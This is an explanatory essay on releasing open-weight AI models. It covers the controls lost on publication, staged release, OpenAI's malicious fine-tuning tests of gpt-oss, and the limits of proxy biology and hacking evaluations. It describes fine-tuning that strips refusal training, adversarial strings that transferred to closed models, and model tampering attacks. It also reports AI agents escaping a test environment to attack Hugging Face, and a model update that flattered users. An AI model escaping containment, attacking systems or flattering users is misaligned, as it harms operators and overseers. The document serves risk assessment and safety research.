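# Pre-Release Guidelines for Open-Sourcing Advanced AI: Fine-Tuning Tests and Staged Release

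## What publishing a model's weights changes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights and some fairly simple code to run them has a working copy of the model. Producing the weights is the expensive part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model released in July 2023. Anyone could then rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

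After the first round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of data or tasks to change what it does. Refusal training is one kind of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for far less than the original training cost.

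The main alternative to publishing is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers and let people use the model through a website, or through other software that connects to it by an API (application programming interface). ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public without restriction. Hosted fine-tuning, which lets users fine-tune a model while the provider keeps the weights, falls in between. Most models called "open source" are strictly only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data and code. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" loosely, for any model whose architecture and weights are free to download. They disregard licence terms because, they argue, someone planning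 serious harm will ignore them.

### Four controls that end with publication

Many safeguards are software, separate from the model, that a provider runs to block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can release the same filters with the weights, but users then decide whether to run them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the firm Stability AI, came with a safety filter that users could disable by changing one line of code. Seger and colleagues recount that, for later versions, the firm instead removed inappropriate content from the training data.

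Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but a user can train it away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work onerous. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Giving a model a dangerous skill it lacked is harder, since it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service. With a closed model, however, the provider can inspect the data customers submit and can shut the service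 down.

It is less clear than it was in 2023 how many people could do this with the largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that running and fine-tuning today's biggest open models takes so much computing and skill that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors rather than hobbyists. It also acknowledges that this barrier offers limited protection, because one capable group can fine-tune a model once and share the altered copy with everyone else, though the recipients would still need hardware to run it.

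Publishing a model's weights also prevents the developer from monitoring how the model is used on other people's machines. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Nobody does this for a copy on a stranger's machine, so the developer cannot enforce its rules, see patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source.

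Finally, nobody can recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, which Casper and colleagues put at over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy. Corrected versions help only those who install them. Seger and colleagues note that updates to ordinary software usually improve the program for the person who installs them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so the users who most wanted that ability have the most reason to keep the old version.

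A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. Testing and staged release are therefore useful only if they come before the weights are published.

Supporters of open weights largely accept this description. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both campaign for open models, wrote in a joint paper that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights (reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). They added that a system's risk depends not only on its openness but also on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Supporters and opponents of open weights disagree about how much the lost controls matter.

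### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that a model's safe behaviour under closed access does not guarantee safe behaviour after release. Testers who examine a model behind an API observe it together with its filters and refusal training. After publication, other people can remove the filters, undo the refusal training and add abilities. Seger and colleagues concede that no test reveals everything a closed model might do either, but publication also allows later modifications that nobody could have tested in advance.

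An obvious reply is that people said similar things about open-source software, and there openness has mostly helped the defenders. Seger and colleagues take this seriously and answer it with a scheme from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask five things about any publication that could help both attackers and defenders:

- whether either side would have got hold of the knowledge anyway;
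- whether they can absorb and apply it;
- how many extra people will work on defences;
- whether effective fixes exist;
- how hard it is to spread the fixes.

The factors on this list favor publishing ordinary software. Attackers tend to find its flaws anyway, a patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. The case for publishing advanced AI models is weaker. Developers don't understand the models well enough to find the cause of many failures, their fixes are partial, some harms require changes in society rather than in code, and updates reach only users who choose to install them. Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same method then worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

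The paper tentatively concludes that openness in AI favours offence more than openness in software does. I think the caution is justified, because the five questions have different answers for different harms. If attackers can use a model to find flaws in ordinary software, defenders can use the same model to look for them first and issue patches. Defences against a new pathogen take far longer to make and distribute.

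An incident in July 2026 supports the defenders' side. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reported that Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, whose guardrails could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. Jernite said the company then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. This is one case, told by a company whose business depends on open models, and a closed provider could meet the same need if it gave known defenders wider access before an attack.

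In the last step, Seger and colleagues consider models capable enough to materially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack critical infrastructure, or manipulate people on a large scale. They conclude that some of these models will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Defences improve and societies adapt, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year may be safe to publish later.

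They did not claim that existing models were too risky, and in the same footnote they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere in the paper, they called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm. The two statements are consistent if the second is a planning assumption rather than a forecast, but a reader who sees only one will get a different impression of how alarmed they were. Three years later, the question is less hypothetical. Closed developers report that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds, and a UK government estimate cited by Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* puts the leading open models only four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber skills.

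### How much of the benefit needs public weights

Seger and colleagues judged that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and most AI. For highly capable models, they went through the usual arguments for openness and asked how much of each benefit would remain if developers shared the weights less widely.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for biases, security holes and gaps between a developer's claims and the model's behaviour. The paper rates this scrutiny as most useful for complicated problems, including behaviours that appear only after fine-tuning, and less useful for simple bugs, which a developer can fix in-house once someone reports them. The substitutes it offers are auditors with privileged access, bounties for people who report failures, and outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. However, the paper acknowledges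 that a developer that chooses its own examiners may choose friendly ones, and OpenAI's trial bounty for ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions but few discoveries that its own testers had missed. In July 2026 a group of technology companies put the objection more bluntly in an open letter, writing that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

The paper finds that openness contributes most to progress by letting users customise models. Users can adapt an open model to a neglected language or a specialist task, run it without an internet connection, and keep sensitive records on their own machines. They can also save money. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Seger and colleagues suggest gated download, in which the developer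 gives the weights only to vetted recipients, as a less risky way to serve such users. That might work for a bank, but it seems unlikely to work for a small team that no developer has heard of.

Seger and colleagues' 2023 assessment of the benefits for safety research is now dated. They expected public weights for the largest models to do little for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), because the methods could not yet handle models of that size and academics often lacked the computing power to run them. In 2026 Casper and colleagues, including Seger, credited the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. In 2023 Seger and colleagues expected the smallest gain to be in advancing the frontier itself, since few outside the big laboratories have the money and talent to do so, and they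 doubted that faster progress of this kind was a benefit at all.

Publishing weights also affects who has power over AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: wider participation in building it, using it, profiting from it and governing it. Public weights help most with building and least with governing, since downloading a model gives the public no say in a laboratory's decisions. Openness can even entrench the original developer, which can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire from the community that made them.

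Those who value openness more highly argue that the alternative is a few companies owning all the best models and setting the terms for everyone else. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported that this was a central argument of the July 2026 letter to the US government from 25 firms, including those three. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and holds that government restriction is now the greater risk because of its harm to innovation and liberty. Seger herself, in the MIT Technology Review article, said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent mass concentration of power.

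Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed models. The 2023 paper had already warned that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor and act. Seger and colleagues could accept most of that, since their claim depends on the results of an assessment.

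### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues ask developers and governments to recognise that some models will be too risky to open at first. They ask developers to base each release decision on a rigorous risk assessment and to consider alternatives to full publication. They want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to work out together which combinations of model components (weights, code, data) are safe to release. They also want governments to oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, because developers may not do all this voluntarily.

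Of the alternatives, the paper describes staged release in the most practical detail. The developer offers successively larger versions of a model through an API, watches how people use and misuse each one, and adds safeguards before releasing the next. (OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019; other schemes widen the group of users instead of increasing the model's size.) According to the paper, a developer that has to add many safeguards between stages should expect misuse after publishing the weights, because users could then switch those safeguards off. Staged release delays access for everyone who would benefit, and the developer loses market share to competitors who don't wait. An API also shows only what people attempt under supervision, and unless it allows fine-tuning, it shows little about how they would modify the model.

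Since nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, the paper recommends a more thorough risk assessment than for a closed launch, covering both the model itself and what other people could make of it. Assessors should ask how easily someone could strip the safeguards and circulate an "uncensored" copy, and separately how much more dangerous someone could make the model by training it further. Where safeguards come off easily, according to the paper, it is often better to keep the worrying ability out of the model altogether. This advice has held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires any worst-case assessment to analyze harmful fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set lower triggers for such evaluations than closed developers do.

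Assessors cannot predict how strangers will fine-tune a model, so Seger and colleagues call it "crucial" that red-teamers be able to fine-tune it before release. A developer can arrange this through a gated download or a special research API. Downloaded weights can leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and they were public within about a week. An API may limit the data testers can use or the amount of training they can do, which would give them less freedom to fine-tune the model than the public will have after release.

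## Testing a model by fine-tuning it for harm before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune them as freely as any later user could. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to run further tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, measured what the copies could do, and kept them private. Researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to study misuse in 2019, but as of 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

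The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose an adversary to imitate.
2. Train a helpful-only version of the model, which is a test version that no longer refuses requests.
3. Train further versions for greater skill in a dangerous domain, here biology and hacking.
4. Give these versions tasks that they did not meet in training.
5. Compare their scores with those of human experts and other models.

OpenAI wanted to know whether any version of gpt-oss would reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The policy also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI did not fine-tune for this ability because gpt-oss was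 far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to be enough to reach it.

### Why refusal rates miss the question

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

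Gryphon Free Response, one of their biology tests, shows how large the difference can be. It requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. Human experts scored about 20%, and the version OpenAI fine-tuned for biology did better than the experts. Extra skill explains part of the rise. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the helpful-only version could put together information about every stage, so refusal training had been hiding an ability the model already had.

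Refusal rates can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The released gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests, yet it could not complete the hardest of them without help. Refusal rates help predict what happens when ordinary users run the model unmodified, but they are a poor guide to what it can do after someone has trained the refusals away.

### The assumed adversary

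The danger of a fine-tuned model depends partly on who fine-tunes it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a group with strong technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars. The group could retrain gpt-oss substantially but could not build an equally capable model from scratch. This limit makes sense because a group that could build such a model would gain little from downloading OpenAI's.

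To imitate this group, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system behind its o-series reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Few outsiders have tools of that quality, so the test assumed more skill than most attackers would have.

The assumed seven-figure budget was also generous. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $4 million, so a group near the top of the assumed range could rent as much computing power as the original run used. It would mainly lack the expertise, the data, and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run. OpenAI left estimates of the actual cost of malicious fine-tuning for later work.

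Someone could make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it without intending any harm. Much of the knowledge involved has legitimate uses, and Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general science or defensive security could produce dangerous skills as a by-product.

Different kinds of models need to be tested against different attackers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models built specifically for biology, assumes an attacker who wants help designing viruses and can fine-tune the model on public biological datasets. This attacker can get training data more easily than the group OpenAI imagined, which had to gather expert material on harmful skills.

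### Making the modified versions

OpenAI trained the helpful-only version until it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and checked that its scores on general tests, such as graduate-level science questions, held up. Without this check, testers might mistake damage from careless fine-tuning for safety, because a damaged model would do badly on the dangerous tasks.

OpenAI went further with the versions it trained for extra skill in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on specialist material and improved its ability to search the web, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing raised scores on biological risk tests considerably. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in written laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, so OpenAI added training in that skill. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag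 challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text.

A test is informative only if the model has not already seen the answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks from AI, warns that a model can appear more capable than it is when test questions resemble its training data. OpenAI reserved its professional-level hacking challenges for the final test and, because the model could search the web, blocked websites that published solutions. It also wrote a new biology test, TroubleshootingBench, based on procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories that were not available online. The scientists introduced a realistic error into each procedure and described the resulting problem, and the model had to find the cause.

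OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed reasoning model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss scored lower than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below High as well. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 as a rough upper limit on what someone might get out of the closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It also compared gpt-oss with the leading open models to see how much the release would add to what was already public.

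### Biology: large gains, with a remaining weakness

Fine-tuning raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from the model card.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above experts, below o3 |
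| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that depend on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors introduced into published protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below experts and o3 |

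Small differences in these scores mean little. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the version OpenAI released. On the multiple-choice test, the fine-tuned model scores one point higher than o3 in the paper, but o3 scores higher in the model card.

The model answered biology questions well but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. Additional training on protocol errors did not bring it up to expert level. Wallace and colleagues also asked many copies of the model the same multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer, but this did not raise the score. A novice working in a laboratory would need help when things go wrong, so this weakness was a substantial part of the case that gpt-oss had not reached High.

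The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further text-only tests with its own question sets, and on average the model scored about the same as o3. According to the model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design exercises and manual probing, still found the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

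### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

The same approach did very little to improve hacking. Training on capture-the-flag challenges raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the measurement uncertainty, and the model card reports a result three percentage points below o3's.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to plan an attack and carry it out over several connected steps. Wallace and colleagues report that every model scored 0% unless it received hints, but according to the model card, none of them solved a range even with hints. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but it expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

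Fine-tuning improved the model's performance much more in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to web browsing, and neither helped with hacking. The hacking tasks had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its hacking attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from misjudging how long its tools would take, making mistakes in using them, or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred more puzzles made little difference.

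Another possible explanation is that the training was not good enough. The 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI tried several alternatives, including training on successful solutions from another model and having the model choose the best of several possible next moves, but none added more than four percentage points. That makes it less likely that OpenAI missed an easy improvement, though all of these attempts used fairly simple tools and much the same kind of puzzle.

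### How many attempts an attacker gets

A single attempt can understate what a model makes possible, because an attacker can run it again. Testers measure this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. It has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI used for its main hacking scores. It needs about 138 attempts to raise that chance to 75%.

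Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it the same way again. Each repeat therefore adds less than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing k with k^α, where α reflects how closely related the attempts are. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as 10 independent ones. They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

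They describe the estimate as naive, and it does depend on a strong assumption. The curve always approaches 100%, which means assuming that the model can eventually solve every challenge. The estimate of 367 is too low if some challenges are beyond the model, and it may be too high if an attacker has better tools than OpenAI used in its test.

Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times on a private copy without anyone noticing, and can confirm a success by running the attack. Wallace and colleagues think this could be practical for a well-resourced group. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system are likely to attract attention. Repetition also helps much less in biology, where checking an answer may mean running an experiment.

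The weak hacking results come from tests of mid-2025 models and should not reassure anyone about current ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

### A poorer or richer adversary

With the results in hand, it is possible to work out roughly how much they depend on the adversary that OpenAI chose.

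An attacker with little money would probably skip the specialist training and only remove the refusals, or download a copy with them already removed. Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that gpt-oss has no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive fine-tuning. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, it also mostly lacks the hardware barrier that protects the largest open models.

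This attacker would still get much of the gain OpenAI found in biology, because most of it came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and the released model could already browse. In hacking, the training barely helped, so the attacker would lose almost nothing by skipping it. The main disadvantage would be having fewer attempts. OpenAI's results are therefore a better guide to what small groups could do than the seven-figure budget suggests.

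A richer adversary could raise the scores further, though nobody knows by how much. It could pay biologists for a much larger set of training examples and train the model on the kind of hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. For hacking, it could train the model on real software flaws, build better tools around it, and afford hundreds of attempts at each target. The protocol-debugging weakness survived OpenAI's targeted training, which is some evidence that more money would not fix it quickly.

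METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes one such adversary that the study left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which other people could then build on. It may therefore be a mistake to choose the adversary by considering only what malicious groups can afford, since the richest organisation willing to publish its modified version also matters.

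OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the training methods of 2025, but people will still have the weights years later, when better methods may be cheap and widely known. A developer could allow for this by assuming a more capable adversary than any that exists at release, or by requiring a wider gap between the test results and the threshold.

### How close the test came to the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case, but they admit that they may have underestimated it in several ways. Their training sets were small and did not cover all the relevant skills. They gave the model only a basic browser and terminal, although other researchers had gotten better hacking results by dividing the work among several cooperating copies of a model. They also did not restore the filtered documents. They note that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so further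 training on such documents might achieve more than reinforcement learning did.

All three limitations make the model look safer than it is. If a fine-tuned version reaches a threshold, the developer has shown that the danger is real, but if it doesn't, they have shown only that one team with particular data, particular tools and limited time failed to get there. The model card makes the same point by calling its hacking scores likely lower bounds.

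A negative result is still evidence, and it is stronger the harder the team tried and the further below the threshold the model ended up. OpenAI made a serious effort, using its best training system and trying several alternative methods, which also failed. It is harder to judge how far below the threshold the model was. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold in biology, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. A modest improvement that OpenAI failed to find could therefore have mattered.

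Outsiders can't measure how far the model was from the High threshold either. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it makes a broad judgement based on test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other factors. It later added that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The model card gives expert scores that OpenAI treats as indicative, but doesn't state which combination of them would have stopped the release. The meaning of an expert score can also be unclear, as with the 54% for ProtocolQA, which is the experts' consensus score in the model card but the 80th percentile of individual experts in the paper.

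OpenAI deserves credit for inviting criticism before the release. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of those. Some of the changes improved the test considerably. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, for instance, and OpenAI corrected problems that had made an earlier version overestimate the models' performance.

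The review was narrow, however. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A confidentiality agreement also let OpenAI review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

Testing a fine-tuned open model on its own doesn't show how much it adds when an attacker also has a closed model and turns to the open one wherever the closed one refuses. A reviewer recommended measuring this, but OpenAI declined, replying that its closed models rarely refused the test questions, so the measurement would reveal little. That is true of these tests, because most of them are proxy evaluations, harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. In a real attack, the closed model would presumably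 refuse more often, and an open model that is weaker overall could still supply the missing steps.

### Testing only a helpful-only version

Thinking Machines, a US AI company, ran a simpler study before it released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The company reported that the fine-tuned versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to open models that were already available. It tested the models' abilities and did not measure uplift in a trial with people, so it found only that the models could do nothing dangerous that existing open models could not.

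This design can show whether refusal training is hiding a dangerous ability, as it was with gpt-oss on the questions about biological threats. It also covers the most likely modification, removing refusals, which is cheap and which many people do. Small developers can afford this test, and every developer of open weights could reasonably run it.

A helpful-only test cannot show what the model might learn from further training. Thinking Machines calls its study an attempt to draw out worst-case capabilities, but it describes no training to increase skill in biology or hacking, which was half of what OpenAI did. The omission probably matters more in some domains than in others. With gpt-oss, a helpful-only test would have missed the gains from extra web-browsing practice and specialist training in biology, but it would have missed little in hacking, where specialist training achieved little.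 OpenAI learned this only by doing the training, and Thinking Machines cannot assume that Inkling would behave the same way.

The company also published no scores from the fine-tuning study, so readers can't tell how close the helpful-only versions came to the best existing models, or how much their scores rose when the refusals disappeared. Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations to test the models before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Where the testers examined safeguards, they found them no weaker than those of existing open models. Otherwise, they reported nothing that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what those models allowed. These findings support the company's conclusion about Inkling as released, but they don't replace a test of what a skilled group could turn it into.

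Thinking Machines had a reasonable excuse for not going further. The company said Inkling was not among the most capable models, and attackers could already download models at least as strong. This excuse weakens as a developer's models get closer to the frontier, and the company accepts that it will have to change its approach as its models improve.

### The lack of a standard method

Casper and colleagues report that no standard procedure exists for fine-tuning tests, so developers may test differently. This makes the differences between these two studies more important. Results can change with the training data, the length of training and other technical settings, and testing every combination is impractical. A safeguard or model that looks safe under one kind of fine-tuning may fail under another.

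Fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model. People can also merge two models, compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, or cut parts of it out, and researchers have found that each of these can weaken safety. OpenAI tested none of them on gpt-oss. They are probably less important than fine-tuning for teaching a model new skills, but a full worst-case assessment would have to cover them.

Such refinements do not yet matter for most developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may overlook harmful abilities that fine-tuning would bring out, and that they have an incentive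 to add superficial safeguards that do well in whatever test they choose.

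## What test scores say about real-world misuse

A fine-tuning test, however thorough, produces only a score. To decide whether a release is dangerous, a developer has to infer from that score what people would do with the model. Developers usually reason that if the model does as well as experts on a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, it would let people without expertise do something that used to take an expert, and so more people would cause serious harm. Each of these conclusions needs an extra assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, the model may look more or less dangerous than it is.

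Most of the evidence comes from biology, where testers cannot ask anyone to perform the real task.

### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

A proxy evaluation relies on a harmless task needing the same skills as the dangerous one, but the harmless task may need fewer. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, ProtocolQA, the error-finding test that OpenAI also used on gpt-oss, has 82 multiple-choice questions. Choosing the right correction from a list is easier than coming up with it, and the errors written into the questions may not resemble those made in a laboratory.

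*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, 2026) is a more realistic test, built from changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments. In each of its 149 tasks, which cover nine areas of biology, a model has to work out the change. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models that look expert on multiple-choice questions may therefore still make many mistakes in ordinary laboratory planning, though the scores don't distinguish mistakes that would ruin an experiment from those that would only delay it.

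A proxy can also understate what a model makes possible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can raise a system's capability well above that of the model alone. It can even get the model to give help it would otherwise withhold. Tests of the model without scaffolding will miss both effects.

Testers can occasionally check a proxy against the physical world. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing instructions for a robot that handles liquids. Leading models match or beat experts on it. In one laboratory check, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol that the robot used to join pieces of DNA. This shows that a good answer on the screen can work in a laboratory and that a robot can replace some of the manual skill a beginner lacks, though one success is not enough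 to estimate a success rate.

### What a modified model's score predicts

Testers who only write prompts find only the failures their prompts trigger, and someone else may later write a more effective prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* whether modifying a model gives a better idea of what such prompts might achieve.

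Researchers used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, each trained to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six methods that altered the model's weights or internal activity, and measured the result with multiple-choice questions. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack without telling the other researchers how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 versions.

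Tests that modified the model also helped predict how badly a version would fail under the most successful prompt attack. Predictions based on four prompt-attack results had a correlation of 0.77 with actual failures. When some of the four results came from modifying the model instead, the correlation was 0.83, and the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to about 69%.

A developer can therefore treat the score after fine-tuning as a fairly cautious estimate of what clever prompting would get out of the same model, though not as a guaranteed upper limit, because the hidden attack did better on five versions. The 65 versions are also weaker evidence than 65 separate models would be, because nearly all were snapshots from eight training methods applied to one model. When Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine models with different kinds of refusal training, fine-tuning again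 tended to be the stronger attack, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. The biology experiments still measured performance on a quiz, so they help estimate a model's highest score but don't show what a person could do with the model.

### Comparing a model with experts

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This difference does not mean that the model is twice as good as a virologist.

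The experts' low score partly reflects the test format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that a person or model has to identify every true statement in a list of four to ten. A list of ten allows 1,024 combinations, only one of which is right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but unlike virologists at work, they could not ask colleagues, take several days or try the experiment again. The expert baseline therefore measures how well virologists answer hard questions under time pressure, which is only part of the ability to grow a virus.

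A score below the experts' is not necessarily reassuring either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, beginners with only the internet scored about 5% on the same test. A model that scored half as well as the virologists would get about 11%, so a beginner who copied its answers would roughly double their score.

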